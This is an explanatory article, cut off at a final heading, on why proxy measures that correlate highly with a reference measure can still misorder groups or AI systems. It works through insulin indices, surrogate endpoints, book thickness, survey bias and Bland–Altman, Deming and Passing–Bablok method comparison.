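# Proxy measures that correlate with a reference measure but put groups or AI models in the wrong order

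## What a proxy measure is asked to do

A proxy measure is a cheaper or quicker measurement used in place of a more expensive or slower one. For example, diabetes researchers often estimate insulin sensitivity (how strongly the body responds to insulin) from a formula applied to a few blood values, because measuring it directly is slow and invasive. Pisprasert, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Limitations in the Use of Indices Using Glucose and Insulin Levels*, used both methods on 240 people without diabetes. The African Americans in the sample were more resistant to insulin than the European Americans according to six formulas, but the two groups were about the same according to the direct measurement, even though each formula correlated with it across the whole sample.

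### Proxies, references and groups

The direct measurement in that study is the hyperinsulinemic euglycemic clamp. Endotext's *Assessing insulin sensitivity and resistance in humans*, a chapter in an online endocrinology textbook, describes the procedure. After an overnight fast, a clinician infuses insulin into a vein at a constant rate, checks blood glucose every five to ten minutes, and adjusts an infusion of sugar solution to keep the glucose steady. The more sugar the patient needs, the more strongly the body is responding to the insulin. The formulas take much less work. HOMA-IR, one of the most common, is fasting glucose times fasting insulin divided by 22.5, and both values come from a single blood sample.

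Here, HOMA-IR is the *proxy* (S in formulas), and the clamp is the *reference measure* (Y), which the proxy stands in for. Medical papers tend to call the reference the gold standard, which slightly overstates its accuracy. Rudvik and Månsson (2018) point out in *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* that nobody has the true value of insulin sensitivity to calibrate against, so researchers check their formulas against an established technique such as the clamp. A reference measure can itself be wrong, but it is the reference because people would rely on it if it cost nothing.

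Suppose you want to know how long a novel is. Counting the words takes a long time, so you look at the thickness of the book instead. Thickness is the proxy and the word count is the reference measure. Thickness is a decent proxy because thick books are mostly long. But hardbacks have stiff boards and often heavier paper, so if you use thickness to compare them with paperbacks, the hardbacks can seem longer even when the word counts are equal or the paperbacks have more words. This is a *misranking*: the proxy puts two groups in a different order from the reference measure, separates groups that are equal on the reference measure, or shows no difference between groups that differ on it.

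A *group* is whatever someone wants to compare with something else. Examples are hardbacks, a population, or one arm of a clinical trial, such as the patients on the drug or those on a placebo. An AI system can also be a group, with its answers as the members.

### Four uses of a proxy

People put proxies to at least four uses, and the uses make different demands.

A proxy may be used to place one individual, as when a doctor wants to know whether a patient is insulin resistant. The error on that patient matters because it can't be averaged out. Rudvik and Månsson illustrate its size with simulated data, setting the correlation between the clamp and QUICKI, a common blood index, at 0.75. They split the simulated people into healthy and insulin resistant by their clamp values. When one person is drawn at random from each group, QUICKI puts the two in the right order 83 times in 100. So even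 with a correlation that many papers would present as good, the index gets about one such pair in six backwards.

**Comparing groups.** An epidemiologist comparing two populations needs their averages. Random errors on individual people largely cancel in a big enough sample, so a measure too noisy for a doctor to use on one patient may still work well for the epidemiologist. But a larger sample does not remove an error that goes in the same direction for everyone in one group. For example, judging the length of books by their thickness would overestimate hardbacks, however many were measured.

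**Estimating a treatment's effect.** A drug trial may track cholesterol when the outcome that matters is heart attacks, or bone density when the outcome is fractures. Such a substitute is called a *surrogate endpoint*. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2020), in *Can measurements show if a treatment works?*, gives two reasons for using one. A change in blood pressure shows up quickly, while finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks can take years. Heart attacks are also fairly rare, so a trial that counts them needs far more participants than one that measures every participant's blood pressure.

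A proxy used to judge an intervention has to change with the reference measure when somebody intervenes. Reprinting a novel on heavier paper makes it thicker without adding a word, so thickness can't show whether a change to a book made it longer, even if thicker books in the library tend to be longer. In medicine, some drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack raised the death rate. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US medical research agency, uses those drugs to show that correlation across individuals is "necessary but not sufficient" for a surrogate endpoint. In most cases, it calls for several randomized trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome itself.

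**Ranking AI systems.** A *language model* is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It replies to a written request, called the prompt, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The same model can do better or worse with a different prompt, different settings or access to a search engine, so evaluators score the *system*, which is the model together with all of these. The glossary for ARIA, a testing programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a similar term. It calls the object of the test an "application", a system built on generative AI (NIST, 2025).

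A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, so that different systems face the same test. One example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. NIST illustrated its statistical methods with results for 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, including this one. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score by machine, but tasks such as writing an essay or advising a customer have no answer key.

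Evaluators increasingly use a *model judge*, a language model that scores the outputs of other systems or picks the better of two. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes automated evaluation, often with a language model as the grader, as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities. The judge's verdict is a proxy for the verdict of a careful human reader. A benchmark score is usually a proxy too, because people usually want a system for the work that the benchmark questions are supposed to represent. Medicine has debated for decades what makes a proxy adequate, but in AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

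Evidence that a proxy works for one of these uses is not evidence that it works for another. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group ties validation to a specific intended purpose, and warns that a measure good enough for one regulatory purpose may not be good enough for another. Rudvik and Månsson likewise hold that what makes a perfect surrogate depends on the purpose of the study. For example, someone could check thickness against word count on a thousand paperbacks, find an excellent match, and still know nothing about how paperbacks compare with hardbacks or how heavier paper affects thickness. Conversely, a proxy that measures individuals poorly may still get the difference between two large groups about right, provided that its errors are random.

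### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Researchers who check a proxy usually start with a correlation coefficient, whatever they plan to use the proxy for. A correlation coefficient is a number that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. Three are in common use, and all run from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) to 1. The example below uses five invented paperbacks to show how the three differ.

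| Paperback | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (thousands) | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Thickness (mm) | 15 | 20 | 18 | 30 | 45 |

*Pearson's correlation* measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each book, take its distance from the average word count (*u*) and its distance from the average thickness (*v*), and multiply the two. Then add up the products and scale the sum so that a perfect line gives 1 or −1:

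$$r = \frac{\sum uv}{\sqrt{\sum u^2 \times \sum v^2}}$$

For the five books, Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is 0.97. It doesn't depend on units or starting points, so r would be the same if the books were measured in inches or each wrapped in 10 mm of padding. It measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. Rudvik and Månsson plot a simulated relationship in which one variable always rises with the other, but along a curve, and r is only 0.78. One or two odd measurements can also change r severely.

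*Spearman's correlation* is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. Replace each word count by its place in the order, from 1 for the shortest to 5 for the longest, and do the same with thickness. If there are no ties and *d* is the difference between a book's two ranks, the formula shortens to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of books. Only B and C are out of place, by one rank each, so ρ is 0.90. Curves no longer matter, and a freak value matters much less. The price is that Spearman's coefficient ignores distances. Book E could run to two million words and ρ would not change.

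The choice between Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can decide which proxy looks better. HOMA-IR and QUICKI both start from the product of fasting glucose and fasting insulin. HOMA-IR divides the product by a constant, while QUICKI takes the reciprocal of its logarithm. Each index is a fixed conversion of the other, like miles per gallon and litres per hundred kilometres, so the two have the same Spearman correlation with the clamp, apart from the sign. Their Pearson correlations with it differ because the conversion is not linear. Rudvik and Månsson note that some published comparisons have found QUICKI better correlated with the clamp and others HOMA-IR. Where those comparisons used Pearson's coefficient, their results depended partly on the shapes of the two formulas.

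*Kendall's correlation* works on pairs. Go through every possible pair of books and ask whether the one with more words is also the thicker one. With C for the number of pairs in which the two measures agree on the order, D for the number in which they disagree, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five books make ten pairs. The measures disagree on one of them, B and C, so Kendall's τ is 0.80. This means that the proxy and the reference put 90% of the pairs in the same order. That interpretation suits a list of AI systems, where the question is often which of two is better. Like Spearman's coefficient, τ ignores distances. C has 20,000 more words than B, but the disagreement would lower τ by the same amount if the gap were 200 words. τ also ignores where in the list a disagreement falls. Swapping the two best systems, which may be the only pair a buyer cares about, lowers it as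 much as swapping the two worst.

All three coefficients depend on which books are on the shelf. Rudvik and Månsson stress that a larger range of measurements will generally give a higher correlation. In the example, removing the long book E lowers Pearson's correlation from 0.97 to 0.85, Spearman's from 0.90 to 0.80 and Kendall's from 0.80 to 0.67. Thickness is as good a guide to the length of the remaining four books as it was before, but those books are more alike, so the same errors have a larger effect on the coefficients.

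None of the three measures *agreement* either, which is how close the two measures' values are on the same subject. Often nobody expects agreement, because the two measures are on different scales, as with millimetres and words, or the blood indices and the clamp. But a comparison of groups needs to know which group each subject belongs to, and the formulas use only a list of paired values, with no term for whether a book is a hardback or a paperback.

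## Why a high correlation does not fix the order of groups

You can estimate a novel's word count from its thickness by working out how many words a pile of paperbacks has per millimetre, then applying that rate to every novel in a shop. The estimate for any one novel may be a few thousand words out, because margins and type sizes vary. Estimates for hardbacks will also be too high by roughly the same amount each time, because their boards add thickness. This constant error is the group's *offset*, the amount by which a proxy is systematically high or low for one group at the same true value.

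In symbols, for a novel in group *g*,

$$S = Y + b_g + e$$

where *Y* is the word count, *S* is the estimate from thickness, *b* is the group's offset and *e* is noise that averages zero within each group. Now take the average of each group. The noise disappears, which leaves the true mean (μ) plus the offset. Subtracting group B from group A gives

$$\text{proxy difference} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

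The proxy's difference between the groups is the true difference plus the difference in offsets, so an offset that both groups share cancels out. The order reverses when the difference in offsets has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude. The correlation between *S* and *Y* does not appear in the equation.

Epidemiologists call an error *differential* when it depends on the group. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) note in *Reflection on modern methods* that an error in a continuous outcome need not bias a comparison if it is unrelated to the group, but a differential error can bias it in either direction.

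### A worked example

Suppose the hardbacks in the shop (A) average 50,000 words and the paperbacks (B) average 52,000. Within each group, the standard deviation (SD), which measures spread around the average, is 10,000 words. The noise has an SD of 4,000 words, and the boards add as much thickness as 3,000 words would. The estimated averages are then 53,000 words for hardbacks and 52,000 for paperbacks, so the hardbacks wrongly appear longer on average.

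Within one group, the variance (the square of the SD) of the word counts is 100. The noise adds 16, so the variance of the estimates is 116. The two measures share the variance of 100, so the within-group correlation is 100/√(100 × 116), or 0.93.

Now pool equal numbers of hardbacks and paperbacks. The true averages lie 1 above and below the overall average, which adds 1 to the variance of the word counts. The estimated averages lie 0.5 either side, which adds 0.25 to the variance of the estimates. Because these two gaps run in opposite directions, the covariance (the amount the two measures share) falls by 1 × 0.5:

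$$r = \frac{99.5}{\sqrt{101 \times 116.25}} \approx 0.92$$

Without the boards, the pooled correlation would have been 0.93, so the error that reversed the order of the groups lowered it by about 0.01. A validation study of 240 novels couldn't detect a difference that small, since its 95% confidence interval around 0.92 would run from roughly 0.90 to 0.94. Even if the boards added the equivalent of 10 thousand words, which would make hardbacks look 8 thousand words longer than paperbacks, the pooled correlation would still be 0.83.

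If the validation study covers only one of the groups, the offset does not affect the correlation, because it shifts every measurement by the same amount. Real offsets can be large. *Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003) re-plots a comparison of ultrasound with magnetic resonance imaging on 40 kidneys, in which the volumes from the two methods differed by about 25% on average. If one hospital used ultrasound and another used magnetic resonance, a comparison of their patients' kidneys would include the full difference between the methods.

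### Four errors

An offset can *invent* a difference between equal groups, or *erase*, *exaggerate* or *reverse* a real one, depending on the sizes and directions of the two differences. The table uses the same novels and changes one or two numbers at a time. All numbers are in thousands of words, and the paperbacks have no offset.

| Error | True means (hardback, paperback) | Offset of hardbacks | Proxy means (hardback, paperback) |
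|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 52, 52 | 3 | 55, 52 |
| Erased | 50, 52 | 2 | 52, 52 |
| Exaggerated | 50, 52 | −3 | 47, 52 |
| Reversed | 50, 52 | 3 | 53, 52 |

The insulin formulas produced a false difference between African Americans and European Americans. An offset can also hide a real difference. It is unlikely to cancel the difference exactly, but it may shrink it enough that a small study fails to detect what is left.

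Exaggeration is the only one of the four that keeps the groups in the right order. It still matters to anyone who needs to know the size of the gap, such as a health service deciding whether a difference justifies a programme. It can happen even when no group has its own offset, because a formula that underestimates low values and overestimates high ones for everybody widens every gap. Rudvik and Månsson warn that a statistical test on such a formula's results might show a significant difference between groups when a test on the clamp results would not.

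### What more data does to each kind of mistake

A proxy without an offset can also put two groups in the wrong order by chance, but a larger sample makes this less likely. If an offset is big enough to reverse the order, a larger sample makes the wrong order look more certain.

The usual measure of certainty is *z*, the observed gap divided by its standard error (the typical size of the gap's sampling error). By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant when *z* is beyond about 2. With *n* novels in each group, the standard error of the gap between the estimated averages is √(116/*n* + 116/*n*). The expected gap is 1 thousand words in the wrong direction. With 1,000 novels per group, the standard error is 0.48 thousand words and *z* is about 2.1, which is statistically significant. With 10,000 per group, *z* is about 6.6.

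The next table gives the chance that the hardbacks wrongly come out ahead, with and without the boards. It assumes that sampling errors are normally distributed.

| Novels per group | Wrong order without an offset | Wrong order with an offset of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 58% |
| 100 | 9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 60,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | practically never | practically always |

A larger sample can make up for noise but not for the offset. Here noise raises the variance from 100 to 116, so measuring 16% more novels makes up for it. For very unreliable measurements, Van Smeden and colleagues put the necessary increase at fiftyfold or more, which is large but still possible.

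The alternative is to count the words in a few books. With 22 novels of each kind, the estimated gap between their average word counts would typically be off by about 3,000 words, the same error as from measuring the thickness of every novel ever printed. Those 44 counts would put the paperbacks first about three times in four, but a huge sample of thicknesses would almost never do so.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States had this problem on a national scale. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with counts of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest survey, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 its estimate was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.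 By May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people had 95% confidence intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

The error in those surveys came mostly from who was reached and who answered, not from how the answers measured vaccination. It is therefore not quite an offset in the sense used here, but it affects an average in the same way. If the bias stays the same, *z* grows with the square root of the sample size, which is why ten times as many novels raised it from 2.1 to 6.6. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same growth for election polls whose respondents differ from the electorate. In the poll it examines, from the 2024 US presidential election, the states with bigger samples had bigger errors in the estimate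 of Trump's vote share.

Bradley and colleagues also compared the surveys' rankings of the states with the CDC's. In March 2021 the Facebook survey's ranking had a Kendall correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, so it put about a third of all pairs of states in the wrong order. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, and only about one pair in nine was in the wrong order. Yet the survey overestimated state uptake by at least as much in May as in March. The offset model allows for this, because an error common to all the states does not change their order. The ranking may have improved because the states' true rates had moved further apart by May, so that differences in error between states could reverse fewer pairs.

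### Unequal slopes

Boards add the same thickness to a novella and an epic, but heavier paper adds more to the epic. To allow for this, give each group its own slope *k* as well as its own starting point *b*:

$$S = b_g + k_g Y + e$$

The difference between the proxy averages becomes

$$(b_A - b_B) + k_A\mu_A - k_B\mu_B$$

so that the error now depends on how high the groups score. Suppose that the hardbacks have no boards but are printed on paper 6% thicker. Their slope is 1.06, and the paperbacks' slope is 1. Hardbacks that average 50 thousand words then look like 53, ahead of paperbacks with 52, exactly as before. But if the hardbacks are novellas that average 20 thousand words and the paperbacks average 22, the estimates are 21.2 and 22, and the order is right. With a true gap of 2 thousand words, the reversal starts once the hardbacks average more than about 33 thousand. Someone who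 checked the order on novellas would be wrong to rely on it for full-length novels.

Psychologists face the same two problems when they give a questionnaire to different groups. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats*, which compares versions of a questionnaire on tobacco dependence, explains that researchers can test for equal slopes using only how the answers vary together. To compare the groups' averages, they also need equal intercepts, meaning that people with the same level of dependence give the same average answer in both groups. If the intercepts differ, the comparison is meaningless until researchers remove the bias. A correlation coefficient also describes only how two measures vary together, so it doesn't show whether the intercepts are equal.

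### A perfect correlation inside each group

The groups in the worked example would still be in the wrong order if the correlation were higher than 0.92. Without noise, every novel of the same length and binding would have exactly the same thickness. The correlation would then be 1 within each group and 0.99 in the pooled data, but the averages would still be 53 and 52.

Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, prove the general point with a drawing. They were writing about clinical trials, where some researchers believed that a surrogate endpoint was safe to use in a new trial if it had correlated very highly with the true outcome within each arm of an earlier one. The drawing has the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the true outcome on the vertical axis. Because the correlation is perfect, the patients in the control arm all lie on one straight line,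 and those in the experimental arm all lie on another. Both lines start at zero, and the experimental arm's line is steeper.

When the true outcome plotted against the surrogate forms a straight line in each arm, an arm's average outcome is the height of its line at its average surrogate value. Suppose that the outcome equals the surrogate in the control arm and is one and a half times the surrogate in the experimental arm. If the surrogate averages 50 in the control arm and 40 in the experimental arm, the outcome averages 50 and 60, respectively. The treatment lowered the surrogate and raised the outcome, even though the surrogate predicts every person's outcome exactly within each arm. With other values, the outcome can rise or fall while the surrogate stays the same.

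A treatment might change the slope by lowering the surrogate without affecting the disease. Baker and Kramer give another possible explanation, using adenomas, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. Two trials had found that aspirin reduced adenomas, and most bowel cancers are thought to start as adenomas, so it was reasonable to hope that aspirin would also reduce cancer. Suppose, however, that some adenomas are dangerous and the rest are harmless. The risk of cancer is then the share of people with an adenoma, times the share of adenomas that are dangerous, times the chance that a dangerous one becomes cancer.

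In an invented example, 40% of people in the control arm have an adenoma, 10% of the adenomas are dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones become cancer, so 2% of people get cancer. In the treated arm, only 30% of people have an adenoma, but 20% of the adenomas are dangerous and half of those become cancer, so 3% of people get cancer. The treated arm has 25% fewer adenomas but 50% more cancers, even though every cancer started as an adenoma.

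This argument describes what could happen and is not evidence that aspirin causes cancer. Baker and Kramer cite a trial of the drug finasteride as a sign that treatments can change the mix of cancers in this way. The treated men had fewer prostate cancers, but a larger share of those cancers were high-grade. Only a comparison of deaths could show whether the larger share of high-grade cancers outweighed the fall in the total number.

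If the two lines in the drawing coincide, a condition that trial statisticians call the Prentice criterion, a lower surrogate always means a lower outcome. If they differ, a researcher who knows both lines from earlier studies can use each arm's line to convert its average surrogate into an average outcome. Baker and Kramer think this is seldom possible, because estimates of the lines are uncertain and different treatments are likely to have different lines.

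### How a wide range raises the correlation

A high correlation may reflect the variety of the sample more than the quality of the proxy. Removing the long book from the shelf of five paperbacks lowered all three coefficients. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, explain why Pearson's coefficient falls when a sample is less varied. Its square is the proportion of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If everyone in a sample has nearly the same body mass index, body mass index can't account for much of the variation in their waist measurements. The correlation therefore falls, but the fitted line between the two measures stays the same apart from random variation.

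Bland and Altman had made the point 25 years earlier with two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the two meters' readings for 17 people. The correlation is 0.88 among people below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above. Bland and Altman say it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in both halves than they do overall. They consider a high correlation "almost guaranteed" because researchers usually test a new method over the whole range of values they expect to meet.

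If the shop's stock were more varied, the correlation would rise even with the same boards and noise. If the word counts in each group had an SD of 5 thousand, the pooled correlation would be 0.75. With the original SD of 10 thousand it is 0.92, and with 20 thousand it would be 0.98. In all three cases, the hardbacks look 1 thousand words longer than the paperbacks but are actually 2 thousand words shorter. A validation study that added short stories and epics to its sample would therefore report a higher correlation, but the proxy would be no better at comparing hardbacks with paperbacks.

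The same arithmetic can give a good proxy a low correlation with its reference measure. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, a 2026 study, reports resting blood oxygen readings from healthy young adults that all lay between 94% and 100%. With so little variation, the correlation between the wearable and the reference device was bound to be low, however closely they agreed. A low correlation across similar people is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will get group averages wrong.

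Correlations across groups, as opposed to individuals, have the same weakness. Suppose that a proxy ranks ten AI systems and gets everything right except for one pair of neighbours, which it swaps. Two systems are each one rank out, so the sum of the squared rank differences is 2 and Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.988$$

Ten systems make 45 pairs. The proxy orders 44 of them the same way as the reference and reverses one, so Kendall's coefficient is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.956. A coefficient that high would look excellent in a validation study, but anyone who used the proxy to choose between the two reversed systems would pick the worse one. If the proxy swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, every system would be in the wrong place, but Spearman's coefficient would still be 0.94 and Kendall's 0.78. The coefficients stay high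 because the proxy still ranks the strong systems above the weak ones.

### When the true gap is large enough

Most of these examples have small gaps between the groups. If paperbacks were 20,000 words longer than hardbacks, the hardbacks' boards could not plausibly be thick enough to reverse the order. A defender of proxies could reasonably say that large differences are the ones that matter, and that a decent proxy will get those right.

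A proxy puts two groups in the right order when the true gap between them is larger than the difference in their offsets. A user who sees only the proxy's gap can sometimes work out the order if they know the most the offsets can differ. If the offsets can't differ by more than 3 thousand words, then a proxy gap of 8 thousand means a true gap of at least 5 thousand in the same direction, apart from sampling error. With a proxy gap of 1 thousand, the true order could be either way. The limit usually comes from applying the reference measure to some members of each group and checking how far the proxy differs from it.

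A pooled correlation does supply a limit, but a loose one. *When is correlation transitive?*, an online essay on the mathematics of correlation, proves a bound on how weak the correlation between two variables can be when both correlate with a third. If one of the variables is membership of a group, the bound applies to the order of groups. For two groups of equal size with the same spread, and a pooled correlation *r* between the proxy and the reference, it works out that the order is certain to be right if

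$$\frac{\text{true gap}}{\text{SD within a group}} > \frac{2\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}$$

At a correlation of 0.75, the gap has to be about 1.8 SDs to guarantee the right order. At 0.92 it has to be about 0.85 SDs, or 8.5 thousand words for the novels, and even at 0.99 it has to be nearly 0.3 SDs. These figures assume the worst case, where the correlation falls short of 1 entirely because of an offset. In most data much of the shortfall will be noise, so the proxy often orders groups correctly at smaller gaps, but the correlation alone can't show which ones. The formula also requires a correlation from a sample containing both groups, so a correlation from paperbacks alone gives no limit.

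When a proxy ranks many groups, the gaps between neighbours matter most. Suppose ten systems have offsets drawn from a normal distribution with an SD of 3 points. The proxy will put two systems that are truly 10 points apart in the wrong order about 1% of the time, however much data there is. The chance rises to 12% for systems 5 points apart and 32% for systems 2 points apart. The proxy will probably rank all ten systems correctly if they are evenly spaced over 90 points, but if they are evenly spaced over 18 points, it will on average reverse about three of the nine neighbouring pairs.

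## How clinical chemistry tests a proxy beyond correlation

Clinical chemists, who measure substances in blood and urine, often have to decide whether a new method can replace an old one. Doctors will keep using the same cut-offs, so the new results need to be close to the old ones as well as rise and fall with them. Altman and Bland's *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement* quotes Westgard and Hunt, who wrote in *Clinical Chemistry* in 1973 that the correlation coefficient is "of no practical use in the statistical analysis of comparison data".

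### The difference plot

Bland and Altman's 1986 method starts by subtracting one reading from the other for each subject. The average of these differences is the *bias* between the two measurement methods. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of that average. The two ends of this range are the *limits of agreement*.

For the two breathing meters that correlated at 0.94, the bias was only −2.1 litres a minute, but the differences had an SD of 38.8, so one meter could read 80 litres below the other or 76 above it. Bland and Altman thought that a discrepancy of 10 litres would not affect a patient's treatment but that one of 80 was unacceptable. With only 17 people, the limits were uncertain. The lower one could have been anywhere from −114 to −45, and even −45 would be too wide. A blood oxygen monitor agreed much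 better with the established device. It read 0.42 percentage points lower on average, with limits of −2.0 and 2.8, and they were content for it to replace the older one. They recommend deciding how much disagreement is tolerable, which is a medical judgement, before collecting the data.

Bland and Altman also describe an earlier study of the same two types of meter that found a correlation of 0.992. The researchers then connected the meters so that both measured the same breath, and reported a "material improvement" to 0.996. Bland and Altman comment that if a correlation of 0.99 leaves room for material improvement, people need to rethink what counts as a high correlation.

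The accompanying plot has each subject's difference on the vertical axis and the average of the two readings on the horizontal axis. Altman and Bland meant it as a check on the limits, which assume that the differences don't shift up or down or spread out as the readings get larger. The plot can expose errors that a correlation hides. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which two raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, although one rater scored low values higher and high values lower than the other did.

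A slope in the plot can appear without such an error. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* points out that one appears whenever the two measures have different variances, and noise alone can make them differ. For the paperbacks in the worked example, the estimates from thickness have a variance of 116 and the word counts 100, so the difference would rise by about 80 words for every extra thousand words in the average of the two, even though the errors in the estimates don't depend on a paperback's length. Plotting the difference against the exact word count removes the slope. Bland and Altman use the average of the two readings because they assume that neither method gives the true value.

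### One plot for each group

A shop that applied this method to equal numbers of hardbacks and paperbacks would find that thickness overestimates length by 1,500 words on average, with limits of about −6,900 and 9,900 words. A buyer who could tolerate errors of that size on a single novel would accept thickness as a measure of length. Bland and Altman suggest subtracting a consistent bias, but subtracting 1,500 words from every estimate leaves the hardbacks at 51,500 and the paperbacks at 50,500, still in the wrong order.

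| Novels in the plot | Mean difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | −6.9 to 9.9 |
| Hardbacks | 3.0 | −4.8 to 10.8 |
| Paperbacks | 0.0 | −7.8 to 7.8 |

The separate plots recover the offsets of 3 thousand and 0 words. Someone looking at the combined plot would probably miss them, because two equal groups with the same normal scatter form two visible humps only if their averages are more than two SDs apart, which here means 8 thousand words. These offsets differ by only 3 thousand, so the points merge into a single cloud. To find the difference, someone has to record which books are hardbacks and split the data.

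### Constant and proportional bias

An offset that stays the same from the shortest novel to the longest is a *fixed* or constant bias. *Linear regression analysis for comparing two measurers or methods of measurement* (2010) distinguishes it from *proportional* bias, where the gap between the two methods grows along the range, as with the hardbacks printed on heavier paper. Chemists separate the two biases by fitting a line to the paired results. If both methods use the same units and agree, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. An intercept other than 0 indicates constant bias, and a slope other than 1 indicates proportional bias.

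Ordinary least-squares regression often gives the wrong line because it assumes that the measure on the horizontal axis has no error. Error in that measure spreads the points sideways and flattens the slope. *Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis* (1979) found that the slope is significantly wrong once the SD of the error in a single measurement exceeds 0.2 times the SD of all the measurements on that axis. At a ratio of 0.2, the slope is 4% too low. For estimates from thickness, the ratio is 4 to 10.8, or 0.37, and the slope is 14% too low.

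That paper compared three remedies and found *Deming regression* the most useful. It allows for error in both measures, but the user has to supply the ratio of their error variances, δ (vertical over horizontal). With $s_{xx}$ and $s_{yy}$ for the variances of the two measures and $s_{xy}$ for their covariance, the slope is

$$b = \frac{s_{yy} - \delta s_{xx} + \sqrt{(s_{yy} - \delta s_{xx})^2 + 4\delta s_{xy}^2}}{2 s_{xy}}$$

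If the estimates from thickness are on the horizontal axis and the exact word counts are on the vertical axis, δ is 0 and the formula reduces to $s_{yy}/s_{xy}$. For paperbacks, this gives 100/100, or 1, which is the correct slope. Ordinary regression gives 100/116, or 0.86.

*Passing–Bablok regression* needs no such ratio. *A new biometrical procedure for testing the equality of measurements* (1983) introduced it as a method that makes no special assumptions about how the samples or errors are distributed. It takes the slope between every pair of points and uses the median, so one outlier has little effect. The five invented paperbacks make ten pairs, with slopes from −0.1 to 0.6 mm per thousand words and a median of 0.23. The full procedure shifts the median where necessary so that swapping the axes gives the same line.

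A common rule accepts two methods as equivalent if the 95% confidence intervals from Passing–Bablok regression include 1 for the slope and 0 for the intercept. Cesana and Antonelli (2025), in *Requiem for the Passing–Bablok nonparametric regression*, argue that this is backwards because it assumes the methods agree unless the data show otherwise. A careless study with few samples passes easily because its intervals are wide. Cesana and Antonelli would instead assume that the methods disagree until the intervals lie entirely inside limits set in advance. In their simulations, the Passing–Bablok estimates were unbiased, but the intervals were too wide to fit inside sensible limits.

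Better regression doesn't put the groups in the right order either, because any single rising line keeps the group averages in the same order. The Deming regression line fitted to all the novels together is 1.015 times the estimate, minus 2.3. It converts the hardbacks' average of 53 into 51.5 and the paperbacks' average of 52 into 50.5.

### Errors that belong to one sample

If you estimate a novel's word count from its thickness, a section of glossy photographs will make the estimate too high, and averaging ten measurements won't correct it. Blood tests have the same problem when something else in a patient's blood, such as a drug, affects the reading. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues call these errors *sample-specific effects* in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* (2018), written for the international federation of clinical chemists. The error is systematic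 for one patient, so repeating the measurement cannot reduce it, but across a population of patients these errors look like random noise with its own standard deviation.

The second part of those recommendations builds a model around this distinction. For the difference between two methods, *x* and *y*, on the same sample, Nilsson, Budd and colleagues, in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, write

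$$y - x = b(\mu) + d + e_y - e_x$$

where *b*(μ) is a bias common to all samples with true concentration μ, *d* is the error specific to the sample, and the two *e* terms are the ordinary variation from one reading to the next. Averaging several readings shrinks the *e* terms but leaves *d* as it was. Only a more selective method, one that responds to the target substance and little else, can make *d* smaller.

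These errors average zero across the population the model describes, but not necessarily within each group. If photographs add the equivalent of 5 thousand words, and 30% of hardbacks but 10% of paperbacks contain them, the hardbacks' average rises by 1.5 thousand words and the paperbacks' by 0.5 thousand. Errors that looked like noise in the validation study therefore give the two groups different offsets. An interfering drug would also bias a comparison of two populations if one took it more often.

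Some validation studies can't detect sample-specific errors, because they mix blood from many people before testing it. *Plasma-Free Metanephrine and Normetanephrine Quantification for Clinical Applications*, which describes a new test for two products of stress hormones, acknowledges this limitation in its validation, which checked for interference only in pooled plasma. Pooling dilutes the effect of any one patient's medicines.

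Nilsson and colleagues note that two kinds of patient may produce two separate distributions of differences. In that case they consider the average bias "not meaningful" and recommend identifying the populations, for example healthy and diseased donors, and assessing each separately. When no cause can be found and the outlying samples make up less than a tenth of the total, they think excluding them is often the only reasonable choice. This is sensible for describing typical samples, which is their purpose, but risky for comparing groups, because the excluded samples may be most of the study's data on a minority.

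### When the reference material is the odd one out

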